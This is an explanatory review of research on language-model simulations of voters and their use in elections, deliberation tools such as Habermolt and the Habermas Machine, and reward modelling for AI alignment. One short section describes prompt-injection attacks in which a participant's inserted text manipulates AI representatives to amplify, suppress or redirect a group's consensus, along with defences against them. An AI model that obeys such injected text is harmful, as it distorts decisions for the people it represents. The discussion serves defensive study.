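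Another early study gave the models far more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each, then put each transcript into a language model's prompt. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the models reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports a figure of about 70% for models given only demographic facts.

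### What an interview adds

Both of those figures are ratios, so they don't show how well simple guessing does. The November 2026 version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports how often each method picked exactly the right answer to 150 survey questions. The last column of the table places each method on a scale from 0%, for always guessing the most common answer, to 100%, for matching people's own consistency.

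| Method | Exactly right | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics in the prompt | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers in the prompt | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview in the prompt | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey in the prompt | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics only | 62.2% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey | 75.2% | 79% |
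| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions from demographic facts alone were barely better than giving everyone the same answer. Always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on the ratio scale. Fine-tuning improved predictions much less than better information about the person did.

The prompt never included the person's answer to the question being predicted. The prompted language model reached 72.8% without other people's answers to that question either. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional machine-learning method, reached 72.6% using demographics and the other survey answers, but they had to learn from other people's answers to the target question. A virtual democracy wouldn't have such answers for a new decision, because nobody has voted on it yet.

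A model could score higher than the retest score of 79.5%, because always predicting people's usual answers would be more accurate than repeating their earlier answers. Dividing a model's score by the retest score therefore makes the model look closer to perfect than it is.

An organiser may not need to interview every voter for two hours. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, prediction accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimate that interviewees directly answer about one in ten of the survey questions during the interview, and give some basis for inferring their answers to another four in ten.

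Neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and survey differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Using the group's average as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people made the choices again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A representative built from what people say about themselves may therefore be less reliable when a vote would require the voter to give something up.

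### Questions on unfamiliar subjects

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset by Toubia and colleagues, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Language models given most of a person's answers predicted the rest with 72% accuracy. When the same people answered the questions again, their new answers predicted their earlier ones with about 82% accuracy. These figures include partial credit, so a prediction that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83% accurate.

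In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, political donations and luxury goods. They compared the models' answers with people's on 164 outcomes.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
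| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over having no information about the person. Their advantage over demographic information was small enough to be due to chance. For a vote, the correlation is more useful than accuracy because it measures how well a model predicts which people will give higher answers than others. If every representative gave the same answer, counting a million of them would show only the model's default answer.

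Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was only 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Correlations were lower than average on political questions.

Personal information helped much more in the interview study, perhaps partly because the model was newer, but the topics also differed. The General Social Survey is about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and the other survey questions also covered. The 19 new studies included many topics that the original 500 questions had not covered.

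Two other studies fit this explanation. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulated company finance chiefs and found that predictions were best when the model had the person's earlier survey answers, and weak for first-time respondents. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used a long-running German household survey to predict 183 answers for each of 500 people. The best accuracy was 78.8%, again with partial credit, and the best correlation was 0.59. When the model had the most information, a list of the person's actual answers gave more accurate predictions than a written summary of the person.

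An organiser should therefore ask people about decisions like the ones the system will make. A food charity would probably learn more from 50 questions about donations than from 500 about personality.

### Too little variety

Simulated people tend to resemble one another too much. Peng and colleagues found less variation among the models' answers than among people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Answers based on a person's full profile were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the person's own, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models also tended towards the average when they inferred personality from people's writing, and warns that a low average error does not prove that a prediction is specific to the person.

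In the study by Park and colleagues, simulated answers varied less than real ones, but better information reduced the gap. Answers based on demographics had 70% of the spread of real answers, and those based on interviews and surveys had 87%. The simulated people's opinions also followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and a person's ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in those based on interviews and surveys. In a vote, this error would hide people who disagree with their own side, such as a conservative who wants more money for buses.

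### Elections and group stereotypes

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) notes that hardly any studies have used language models to predict how people vote. In one exception, von der Heyde and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on Germany's 2017 election. The model relied heavily on party identification and overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke. *Hi Gemini* instead asks a model which party a person *should* vote for, given their policy views. That can differ from the party they would choose, so an organiser has to decide which of the two a representative should give.

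Accuracy depends heavily on the ballot. Majumdar and colleagues found that language models matched 84.5% of individual votes when people chose between two candidates in US presidential elections. Language models matched only 6% on the Aarau budget ballot, which listed many projects, and 28% in a survey held before that vote. A neural network trained on the same personal information did slightly better than the language models.

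The language models were also sensitive to the form of the ballot. Their choices were only 71% to 76% consistent across ballots that asked them to pick one project, approve several or distribute points, compared with 97% for people.

A model can predict most votes in a two-way election correctly and still make large errors about particular groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B short profiles of more than 10,000 Americans who had voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly. The profiles included ideology, which strongly predicts whether someone chose Joe Biden or Donald Trump, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well the models do with less predictable voters.

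Claude's prediction of the overall Democratic share in 2020 was about three points off, but its prediction was 10.6 points too low for men and 3.5 points too high for women, so the predicted gap between women and men was 3.6 times the real one. Both models also overstated Republican support among voters without a college education in all three elections. For Native American voters in 2020, both overstated the Democratic share by more than 13 points, although that estimate is based on only 89 people.

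Qi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the facts in the prompt. When the prompt gave only the voter's gender, Claude assigned all the men to one candidate and all the women to the other. Leaving gender out of the full profile cut the largest gender error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. Leaving out education reduced Claude's largest education error by 64%. Neither change significantly reduced accuracy.

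Removing race from the profile had the opposite effect. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within one point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. A blanket rule against using sensitive facts would therefore make predictions less accurate for some groups, so the organiser has to test each fact separately.

Asking Claude several times did not help, because it gave the same vote in all five attempts for more than 99% of people. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its largest racial error for 2020. Real answers from a sample of voters can help correct errors like these. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines combining such answers with a model's predictions.

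Models also predict individuals in some groups more accurately than in others. Gudiño and colleagues predicted liberal and college-educated Brazilians better than others, even after they balanced the training data. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for Americans with more education, higher incomes or moderate views. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points when the model used demographics and 5.2 when it used interviews and surveys. People's own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so better models may not remove the gap.

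### Voting for people who stay away

Representatives could also vote only on behalf of people who would otherwise not take part. Majumdar and colleagues tested this on 252 voters from Aarau. They removed the ballots of people who resembled typical non-voters in having weak digital skills, little political engagement or low trust in institutions. They then replaced some of the removed ballots with ones generated by a language model and measured how far the result moved back towards the outcome with all ballots included.

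The two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, recovered on average about 7.5% more of the lost agreement than funding the most popular projects. When the number of winning projects was held equal, the advantage was 6.7%. Replacing likely non-voters with simulated ballots also helped more than replacing people chosen at random. Likely non-voters had supported some projects that lost without their votes, and the simulated ballots made some of these win again.

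These results favour proportional rules, but the method of equal shares is also stable without AI. When 80% of the voters were missing and AI did not replace them, 84% of the method's winning projects still won. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes.

The test was also easier than simulating the votes of real non-voters. Everyone in it had voted, and most of the useful information came from surveys about the kinds of project they preferred. Removing those preferences from the prompt reduced the match with people's ballots more than removing anything else. People who don't vote will often have skipped the survey too.

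### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are not present. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. It works as follows:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps written notes, called its memory.
2. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks for open deliberations that its memory seems to cover. It joins them and writes a short opinion for the user, who may not know that the deliberation exists.
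3. Agents propose statements that the group could adopt, and every agent ranks all of them.
4. Schulze's method, one of the pairwise-majority consistent rules, selects the leading statement. The website recalculates the result whenever a ranking changes.

Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and they get a weekly email about an action they may want to check.

The agents' opinions were very similar. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". On a measure of similarity in which identical texts score 1, opinions from the same deliberation averaged 0.745 when agents relied on memory and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. Opinions from agents that users ran on other systems averaged 0.747. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive.

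The results match the lack of variety in the survey studies, but the similar opinions may be accurate, since the users may have agreed, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. The results also suggest that a representative should ask its user about a new subject before voting on it, although asking takes some of the time the system is meant to save.

Users had the right to correct their agents, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised such an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects its future contributions but not similar opinions it has already submitted. Users have more to check as their agents join more deliberations.

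### How much people would tell a representative

Users may also choose to tell their agents less than they could. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this choice for two people who share a decision. Each person prefers some value θ on a scale, and the language model starts from a default guess μ. If a person reveals a share α of the relevant information, the representative's expected vote is

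λ(α)·θ + (1 − λ(α))·μ

where the weight λ(α) rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The decision is the average of the two votes. Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and θ, plus the effort of revealing information. Complete disclosure would take infinite effort, so nobody reveals everything.

Suppose two volunteers are deciding how far a driver should go for a donation, and the model's default is 5 miles. With the formulas that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, λ(α) = α and an effort of −ln(1 − α), the equilibrium is:

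| What the two volunteers want | Share each reveals | Decision through representatives | Decision if both vote directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 miles and 8 miles | 67% and 67% | 7 miles | 8 miles |
| 8 miles and 2 miles | 89% and 89% | 5 miles | 5 miles |
| 8 miles and 6 miles | 81% and 0% | 6.2 miles | 7 miles |

When two volunteers agree, each relies partly on the other's effort, so the decision falls one mile short of what both want. Volunteers who disagree reveal more because each has to counter the other. In the last row, the volunteer who wants 6 miles says nothing and still gets a result closer to 6 than a direct vote would give, because the other volunteer's representative is pulled towards the default.

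People whose views are furthest from the model's default have the most to explain. If they lack the time, their representatives will vote more like everyone else's. Representatives can still leave the pair better off overall when voting directly takes a lot of effort. In the first row, this happens if the effort of a direct vote is more than about 2.1 for each volunteer on the same scale, which is the sum of 1 for the missed mile and 1.1 for the effort of informing the representative.

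The analysis covers only two people and one scale, and it assumes honest disclosure. A real user could also exaggerate, as voters can when a system averages their weights.

### Text that changes the result

In the food charity's system, a person who answers dishonestly changes only their own voter model. Language-model representatives that read other participants' text face a further risk called prompt injection, in which a participant submits text meant to change how the models behave.

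*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates attacks in which inserted text manipulates a language model, using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. The inserted text could amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Its effect depended on how opinions were divided and on the style of persuasion. The thesis also develops defences that screen for suspicious text, convert opinions into a structured form and train the model to resist manipulation.

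Habermolt's agents can read every opinion in a deliberation before they propose statements, so one participant's text can reach all of them. A simulated vote can reduce this risk by giving each representative only its own voter's information and a neutral description of the options. But someone still has to write that description, and a slanted sentence in it would reach every representative.

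## How can simulated votes decide how an AI system behaves?

Simulated votes can also help decide how a language model behaves. People disagree about what makes a good answer to a question on abortion or military service, but a developer has to choose how the model responds. The usual training method already combines many people's judgments, although nobody designed it as an election.

### Pooling everyone's answers

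Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer pools the comparisons and fits one reward model, which gives every answer a score. The fit normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

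The reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but not the identity of the person who judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under three conditions, it still ranks answers exactly as a Borda count of everyone's preferences would. The comparisons must be unlimited in number, every pair of answers must be equally likely to come up, and the reward model must be able to give any answer any score.

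This is because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answers with the most actual wins get the highest scores. In the earlier example, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Answer b wins 70% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so the pooled model puts b first even though most voters rank a first.

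Pooling happens to result in the Borda count, a rule that Kahng and colleagues recommend for noisy votes. But the developer did not choose the rule or decide who the voters are. Someone who judges 100 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who judges ten. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can in any Borda count.

Pooling also ignores how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it would bring an average benefit of 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it by four to one.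 A majority vote among separate voter models would make the same mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

### When the pooled model contradicts everyone

The match with the Borda count can fail if the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test such models against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the collective ranking to place one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency, which Schulze's and Copeland's rules satisfy, applies here only when the model can express the majority ranking. The researchers prove that pooled fitting can violate both standards, even with every voter's complete ranking.

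The proof uses six answers in three pairs of near-copies. The version below uses invented numbers and gives length and warmth relative to answer c. Sixty percent of voters like long answers and care four times as much about warmth, so their weights on length and warmth are (1, 4). The other 40% want short answers and ignore warmth, so their weights are (−1, 0).

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Pooled score |
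|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, the larger group because c′ is warmer and the smaller group because c′ is shorter. But the pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.22 and warmth about 0.09, which puts c above c′. Length gets a positive weight because answers a and b differ only in length and 60% of voters prefer the longer one. That weight accounts for most of the majority preference for a and b over c, so the fit gives warmth only a small weight.

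Averaging the two groups' separate weights would have kept c′ above c, because an average cannot reverse a preference that every voter shares. A reward model with unrestricted scores would also respect unanimity, since the Borda count does. Large neural networks are less restricted than a fixed weighted sum but not completely unrestricted, so the theorem does not show how often deployed models make this error.

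As a remedy, Ge and colleagues adapt Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat head to head. Their version fills the ranking from the top, at each position choosing the answer with the most wins among those that keep the ranking achievable by some weighted sum and break no unanimous preference. This satisfies both standards. The method requires the majority preference between each pair of answers, which the researchers suggest getting by first fitting a model to each voter, as virtual democracy does.

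### One reward model per person

If each person has a separate reward model, the developer can choose the voting rule openly. Suppose three people's models score answer A at 5, 5 and 0, and answer B at 3, 3 and 3. A wins a majority vote by two to one and also has the higher total, 10 against 9. B wins under a rule that protects the worst-off person. Rules that add or compare people's scores depend on a 5 meaning the same for everyone, and they let people gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings don't require a shared scale, and they leave less room for exaggeration.

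Simulated votes could shape an AI system's behavior at several points. While running, the system could write several candidate answers, predict how each person would rank them, and return the one that wins the vote. This uses the voter models directly, but it requires predicting every person's view of every candidate.

The developer could instead hold the simulated votes during training, use the results as labels for pairs of answers that nobody has judged, and fit a single reward model to those labels. Running the system would then take no more computation than it does now. But a single model cannot always reproduce the results of the votes, and it would learn any errors that the voter models share.

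A third option is to vote on a written policy, such as one on how far a chatbot should adapt to its user's opinions. People can read and debate a policy before it takes effect, whereas nobody can inspect millions of separate answers. The developer still has to get the model to follow the policy.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds a simulated election over its own output. It writes a statement that a group of people with different opinions might all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. It works like this:

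1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words on average, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model writes a number of candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Schulze's method combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading statements.
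5. The participants rank the statements they are shown and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses these to produce revised statements in the same way, and the participants vote again.

The personalised reward model is a single network shared by all participants, so a new participant supplies a paragraph instead of dozens of comparisons. The developers first had to train it on data from 2,110 people.

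Schulze's method is one of the rules that can give the wrong result because of prediction errors, even when majorities are clear. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that near-copies of a candidate cannot distort, which matters when one model writes dozens of similar statements. Near-copies can distort the Borda count. In the earlier example, removing u and v changed the winner from x to y, and u and v came directly after x in every ranking, as rewordings of x might.

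To compare the machine with people, the researchers paid one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

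The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, reports on tests in which the researchers removed parts of the system. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The small fine-tuned reward model also worked better than a much larger general-purpose model given only instructions.

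Groups became less divided in one set of experiments, where the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Minorities kept some influence. They made up 29% of the participants in divided groups on average, and an analysis of the text estimated that their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in those written after the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population. They warn that the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

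Participants rank the statements that the simulated election selects, and these real votes limit the harm from bad predictions. But a bad prediction can still eliminate a statement before anyone sees it. The essay points out that the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English and suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

### Generative social choice

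When a group has no real common ground, a single statement may say little. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead produce a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants. Their method uses two kinds of query to a language model:

- A discriminative query predicts how highly one person would rate a given statement.
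- A generative query takes a group of people and a number *r*, and writes the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

To represent *n* people with *k* statements, the method looks for a statement that *n*/*k* of the people would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns the statement to them, sets them aside and repeats with everyone else. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

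If both kinds of query are perfect, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This means there is no group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate some statement at or above a given level but are all assigned statements they rate below it. Suppose such a group existed. When the method first assigned a statement to one of its members, the whole group was still available, so the method could have written a statement that *n*/*k* people would rate at that level or higher. Everyone assigned the statement it chose, including that member, must therefore rate it at least that highly, which contradicts the assumption.

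Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both kinds of query. To test its predictions, they gave it the written views on abortion of each of 100 Americans, along with that person's ratings of four statements, and asked it to predict the person's rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two people rated the same statement differently, it correctly identified who rated it higher in 83.3% of cases, so it was not just predicting which statements are popular.

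The researchers then produced five statements from these 100 people's views and showed them to 100 others. They assigned 20 of the new participants to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt from the same survey answers. The difference is small, and the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, which inflates both figures. A violation of the fairness test would have required a group of 20 people with a shared complaint, and the largest such group had five members under the new method and nine under the simple one.

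Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia drop the unrealistic assumption of perfect queries in a 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They allow predicted ratings to be off by a fixed amount and generated statements to fall short of the best possible. The guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow. A group may need to be larger than its fair share, or its preferred statement may need to be better by a wider margin, before the method must satisfy it. The method can be run without knowing how large the errors are, and they prove that no method could do much better. It also accepts a limit on the slate's total length, so a user can ask for 100 words without fixing the number of statements. In four tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion, it beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

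Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, return to the search for a single statement. Under their standard, the proportional veto core, a group of 30% of voters, for example, can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The Habermas Machine's voting rule compares only the candidates it receives, but this guarantee covers every statement the language model could have written. Their algorithm finds an acceptable statement by sampling voters and statements, and they prove that no algorithm can do so with substantially fewer queries. So far they have tested it on synthetic preferences.

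### Consulting simulated people for each answer

Milli and colleagues (2026) proposed simulation-augmented generation, in which a chatbot consults a few simulated people about a contentious question and writes an answer that reflects their range of views. It consults only a few because it cannot question a million before every reply. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) work out which simulated people to consult.

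Suppose the developer has simulations of 1,000 people and room for ten responses. Each person starts with a budget of 1, and each response costs 100. The algorithm starts with a very high score threshold and gradually lowers it. Each person supports any response that their reward model scores above the threshold, and as soon as a response's supporters can jointly afford it, they buy it. A group of 300 people with similar views can therefore buy three of the ten responses.

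This version needs a response from all 1,000 simulations. To save time, the researchers describe each person's preferences on the question as a list of numbers, use the lists to pick ten representative people, and query only their simulations. They prove that the ten responses approximately represent the group. The number of simulations needed grows only with the logarithm of the population, if the sample is random and the simulations resemble the people they simulate.

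In tests on political questions and on personal advice from Reddit, the method represented the simulated people better than random selection or standard clustering did. Kraiczy and colleagues had no access to real people's preferences, so the tests do not measure how well the method represents real people. The researchers also leave open how to turn ten responses into one answer. Unpopular views could lose their representation at this step if the final answer included too little of them. Kraiczy and colleagues mention a more direct approach by Freedman (2026), which generates varied answers and chooses one by a vote among different reward models.

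### Keeping disagreement without identifying voters

Many training datasets do not record who made each comparison, so developers cannot train a separate model for each person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models that together reflect how people's preferences are divided. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. A set that achieves this for every pair is called pairwise calibrated.

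A few reward models can together approximate the share of people who prefer one response to another. If we drew *k* people at random and built one reward model to match each person's preferences, the expected squared error for a pair on which a share *p* of people prefer A would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. This is never more than 1/(4*k*), so some set of five models has an average squared error of at most 0.05 across pairs. A single reward model that always ranks the majority's choice higher has a squared error of 0.09 on a 70–30 split.

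The researchers don't know the real people's models, so they train the reward models one at a time, each on the errors the earlier ones left. On four datasets, sets of two to four models were better calibrated than any single model that always picks one side could be, and the gains levelled off at around six models. A developer could train one version of the chatbot on each reward model, then offer users several answers, let them choose a version, or pick a version at random in proportion to its weight.

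The reward models in the set do not correspond to actual people or groups, because many different populations would produce the same percentages. The percentages are enough for a Borda count but not for plurality, because they do not determine how many people would put each answer first. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population while losing little calibration. This could exclude extreme views, but also the views of a small minority.

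Siththaranjan and colleagues use a single reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled ratings scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method gives the most critical judgments something like a veto, which suits questions of safety better than questions of taste.

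### What the methods cost

| Method | What each person provides | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | As little as one comparison | One model to train, one score per answer |
| Separate model per person | Dozens of comparisons or more | One model per person, and one score per person for each answer |
| Habermas Machine | A paragraph on each question | 160 predictions for 32 candidates and five people |
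| Generative social choice | Written answers and ratings, about 26 minutes in the abortion pilot | One prediction per person for each candidate statement |
| Simulation-augmented generation | Enough information to simulate the person | About ten simulations queried per answer |
| Calibrated set | A few comparisons, with several people judging the same pair | One training run per reward model |

None of these works names a developer that trains a deployed model on votes from separate models of individual people. Developers do use real votes in training, but in a simpler form. Halpern and colleagues report that when several people judge the same pair, developers typically keep only the majority's choice, and that several high-profile systems were trained entirely on such labels. A 51–49 split then produces the same label as a unanimous choice. Bachmann and colleagues write that a few decision-makers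 still make many of the important choices in AI development.

AI developers have supported some of the research. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, several of the researchers behind simulation-augmented generation work at Meta, and OpenAI partly funded *Generative Social Choice*. An earlier pilot of that paper's method surveyed Americans on how far chatbots should adapt to their users and produced five statements summarising public opinion.

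## When are simulated votes more accurate than asking people?

Organisers who simulate votes could often ask people directly instead. For example, a city might want to know whether most residents support a night bus, when 55% actually do. It could invite everyone to vote, question a random sample, or simulate every resident's vote. Each method can give a figure other than 55%, for a different reason.

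### Turnout, sampling and model error

If every resident voted, the count would be exact, but many don't vote. If 30% of supporters and 40% of opponents vote, then for every 100 residents, the 55 supporters cast 16.5 votes and the 45 opponents cast 18. The bus gets 47.8% of the vote and loses. The result would be the same in a city ten times as large. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) warns that abstention can change a result in this way. Majumdar and colleagues used three traits, such as weak digital skills, to identify likely non-voters. In Aarau, each trait applied to between 27% and 48% of voters.

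A random sample has no such bias, but its result varies by chance. If a share *p* of the population supports the bus and *n* people answer, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 400 people and *p* = 0.55, this is about 2.5 percentage points, and the poll shows the correct majority about 98% of the time. The formula applies only if the people chosen reply. If supporters ignore the pollster more often than opponents do, the poll is biased in the same direction as the election.

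Simulating everyone removes both problems and brings in model error. If the models are right about 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents, the predicted support is

0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 53%

and the bus still wins. If they are right about 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents, it is

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 48%

and the bus loses, however many residents the city simulates. The two sets of models have almost the same overall accuracy, 80% and 79.5%, so a test that only counts correct predictions would not separate them. In the second case, the models turn 13.75% of residents from supporters into opponents and only 6.75% from opponents into supporters, a net loss of seven points.

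### How large a poll is a simulation worth?

A simulation is more accurate than a poll when its net error is smaller than the poll's sampling error. The simulation that is two points off is as accurate as a poll of about 620 people, and the one that is seven points off is as accurate as a poll of about 50.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate this number for language models. They take old survey questions with known human answers, have a model generate *k* simulated answers to each, and build a confidence interval from the simulated answers, widened to allow for the model's errors. With a small *k*, the interval is wide and usually contains the real average. As *k* grows, the interval narrows around the model's own average and starts to miss the real one. The largest *k* for which the intervals still usually contain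 the real average, after an adjustment for the widening, shows how many people the model stands in for.

On 385 questions about social and political opinions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was as informative as asking about 58 people. A poll of that size would get the majority on the night bus right only about 78% of the time. When the models imitated pupils answering school mathematics questions, none was as informative as asking many more than 20 pupils. The newest model in that test dates from 2025, but the best of the sixteen models in the 2026 comparison described earlier was equivalent to only 23 people, on a different measure.

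### Correcting the simulation with a small poll

The city cannot know its models' net error without asking some people how they would vote. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to correct for this error. The city would predict everyone's vote, poll a few people, and subtract the average error among those polled from the average prediction.

corrected share = predicted share of everyone − (predicted share in the poll − actual share in the poll)

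Suppose the one-sided models predict 48% support across the city. Among the 400 people polled, they predict 47%, but 54% actually say yes. The models are seven points too low in the poll, so the corrected estimate is 48 + 7 = 55%. This is one point higher than the poll alone would have given because, according to the predictions, the sample contained slightly too few likely supporters.

The standard error of the corrected share is

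√( variance of (prediction − answer) / n + variance of predictions / N )

where *n* is the number of people polled and *N* the number simulated. In a large city the second term almost vanishes. With models that are right 80% of the time for both sides, the difference between prediction and answer is +1 for 9% of people, −1 for 11%, and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of about 0.20. The variance of the answers themselves is 0.2475. The standard error therefore falls only from 2.5 points to 2.2, as if the city had polled about 500 people instead of 400. The one-sided models give the same 2.2 points, because the correction removes their lean.

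Poor models can make the estimate worse. In this example, once the models are right less than about 75% of the time, their errors vary more than people's answers do, and the city would do better to ignore them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by multiplying every prediction by a weight λ. At λ = 1 the method is the one above, and at λ = 0 it is an ordinary poll. The best λ for a large population is the covariance between predictions and answers divided by the variance of the predictions, and the poll supplies an estimate of both. With this weight, the result is essentially never worse than the poll alone. For a poll of 400 and models that are equally accurate on both sides:

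| Model accuracy | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Ordinary poll with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 points | 2.4 points | about 420 people |
| 70% | 2.7 | 2.3 | about 480 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.0 | about 620 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.5 | about 1,100 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 | about 2,100 |

The gains are small until the models are very good. They also depend on the models telling people apart, which language models often fail to do.

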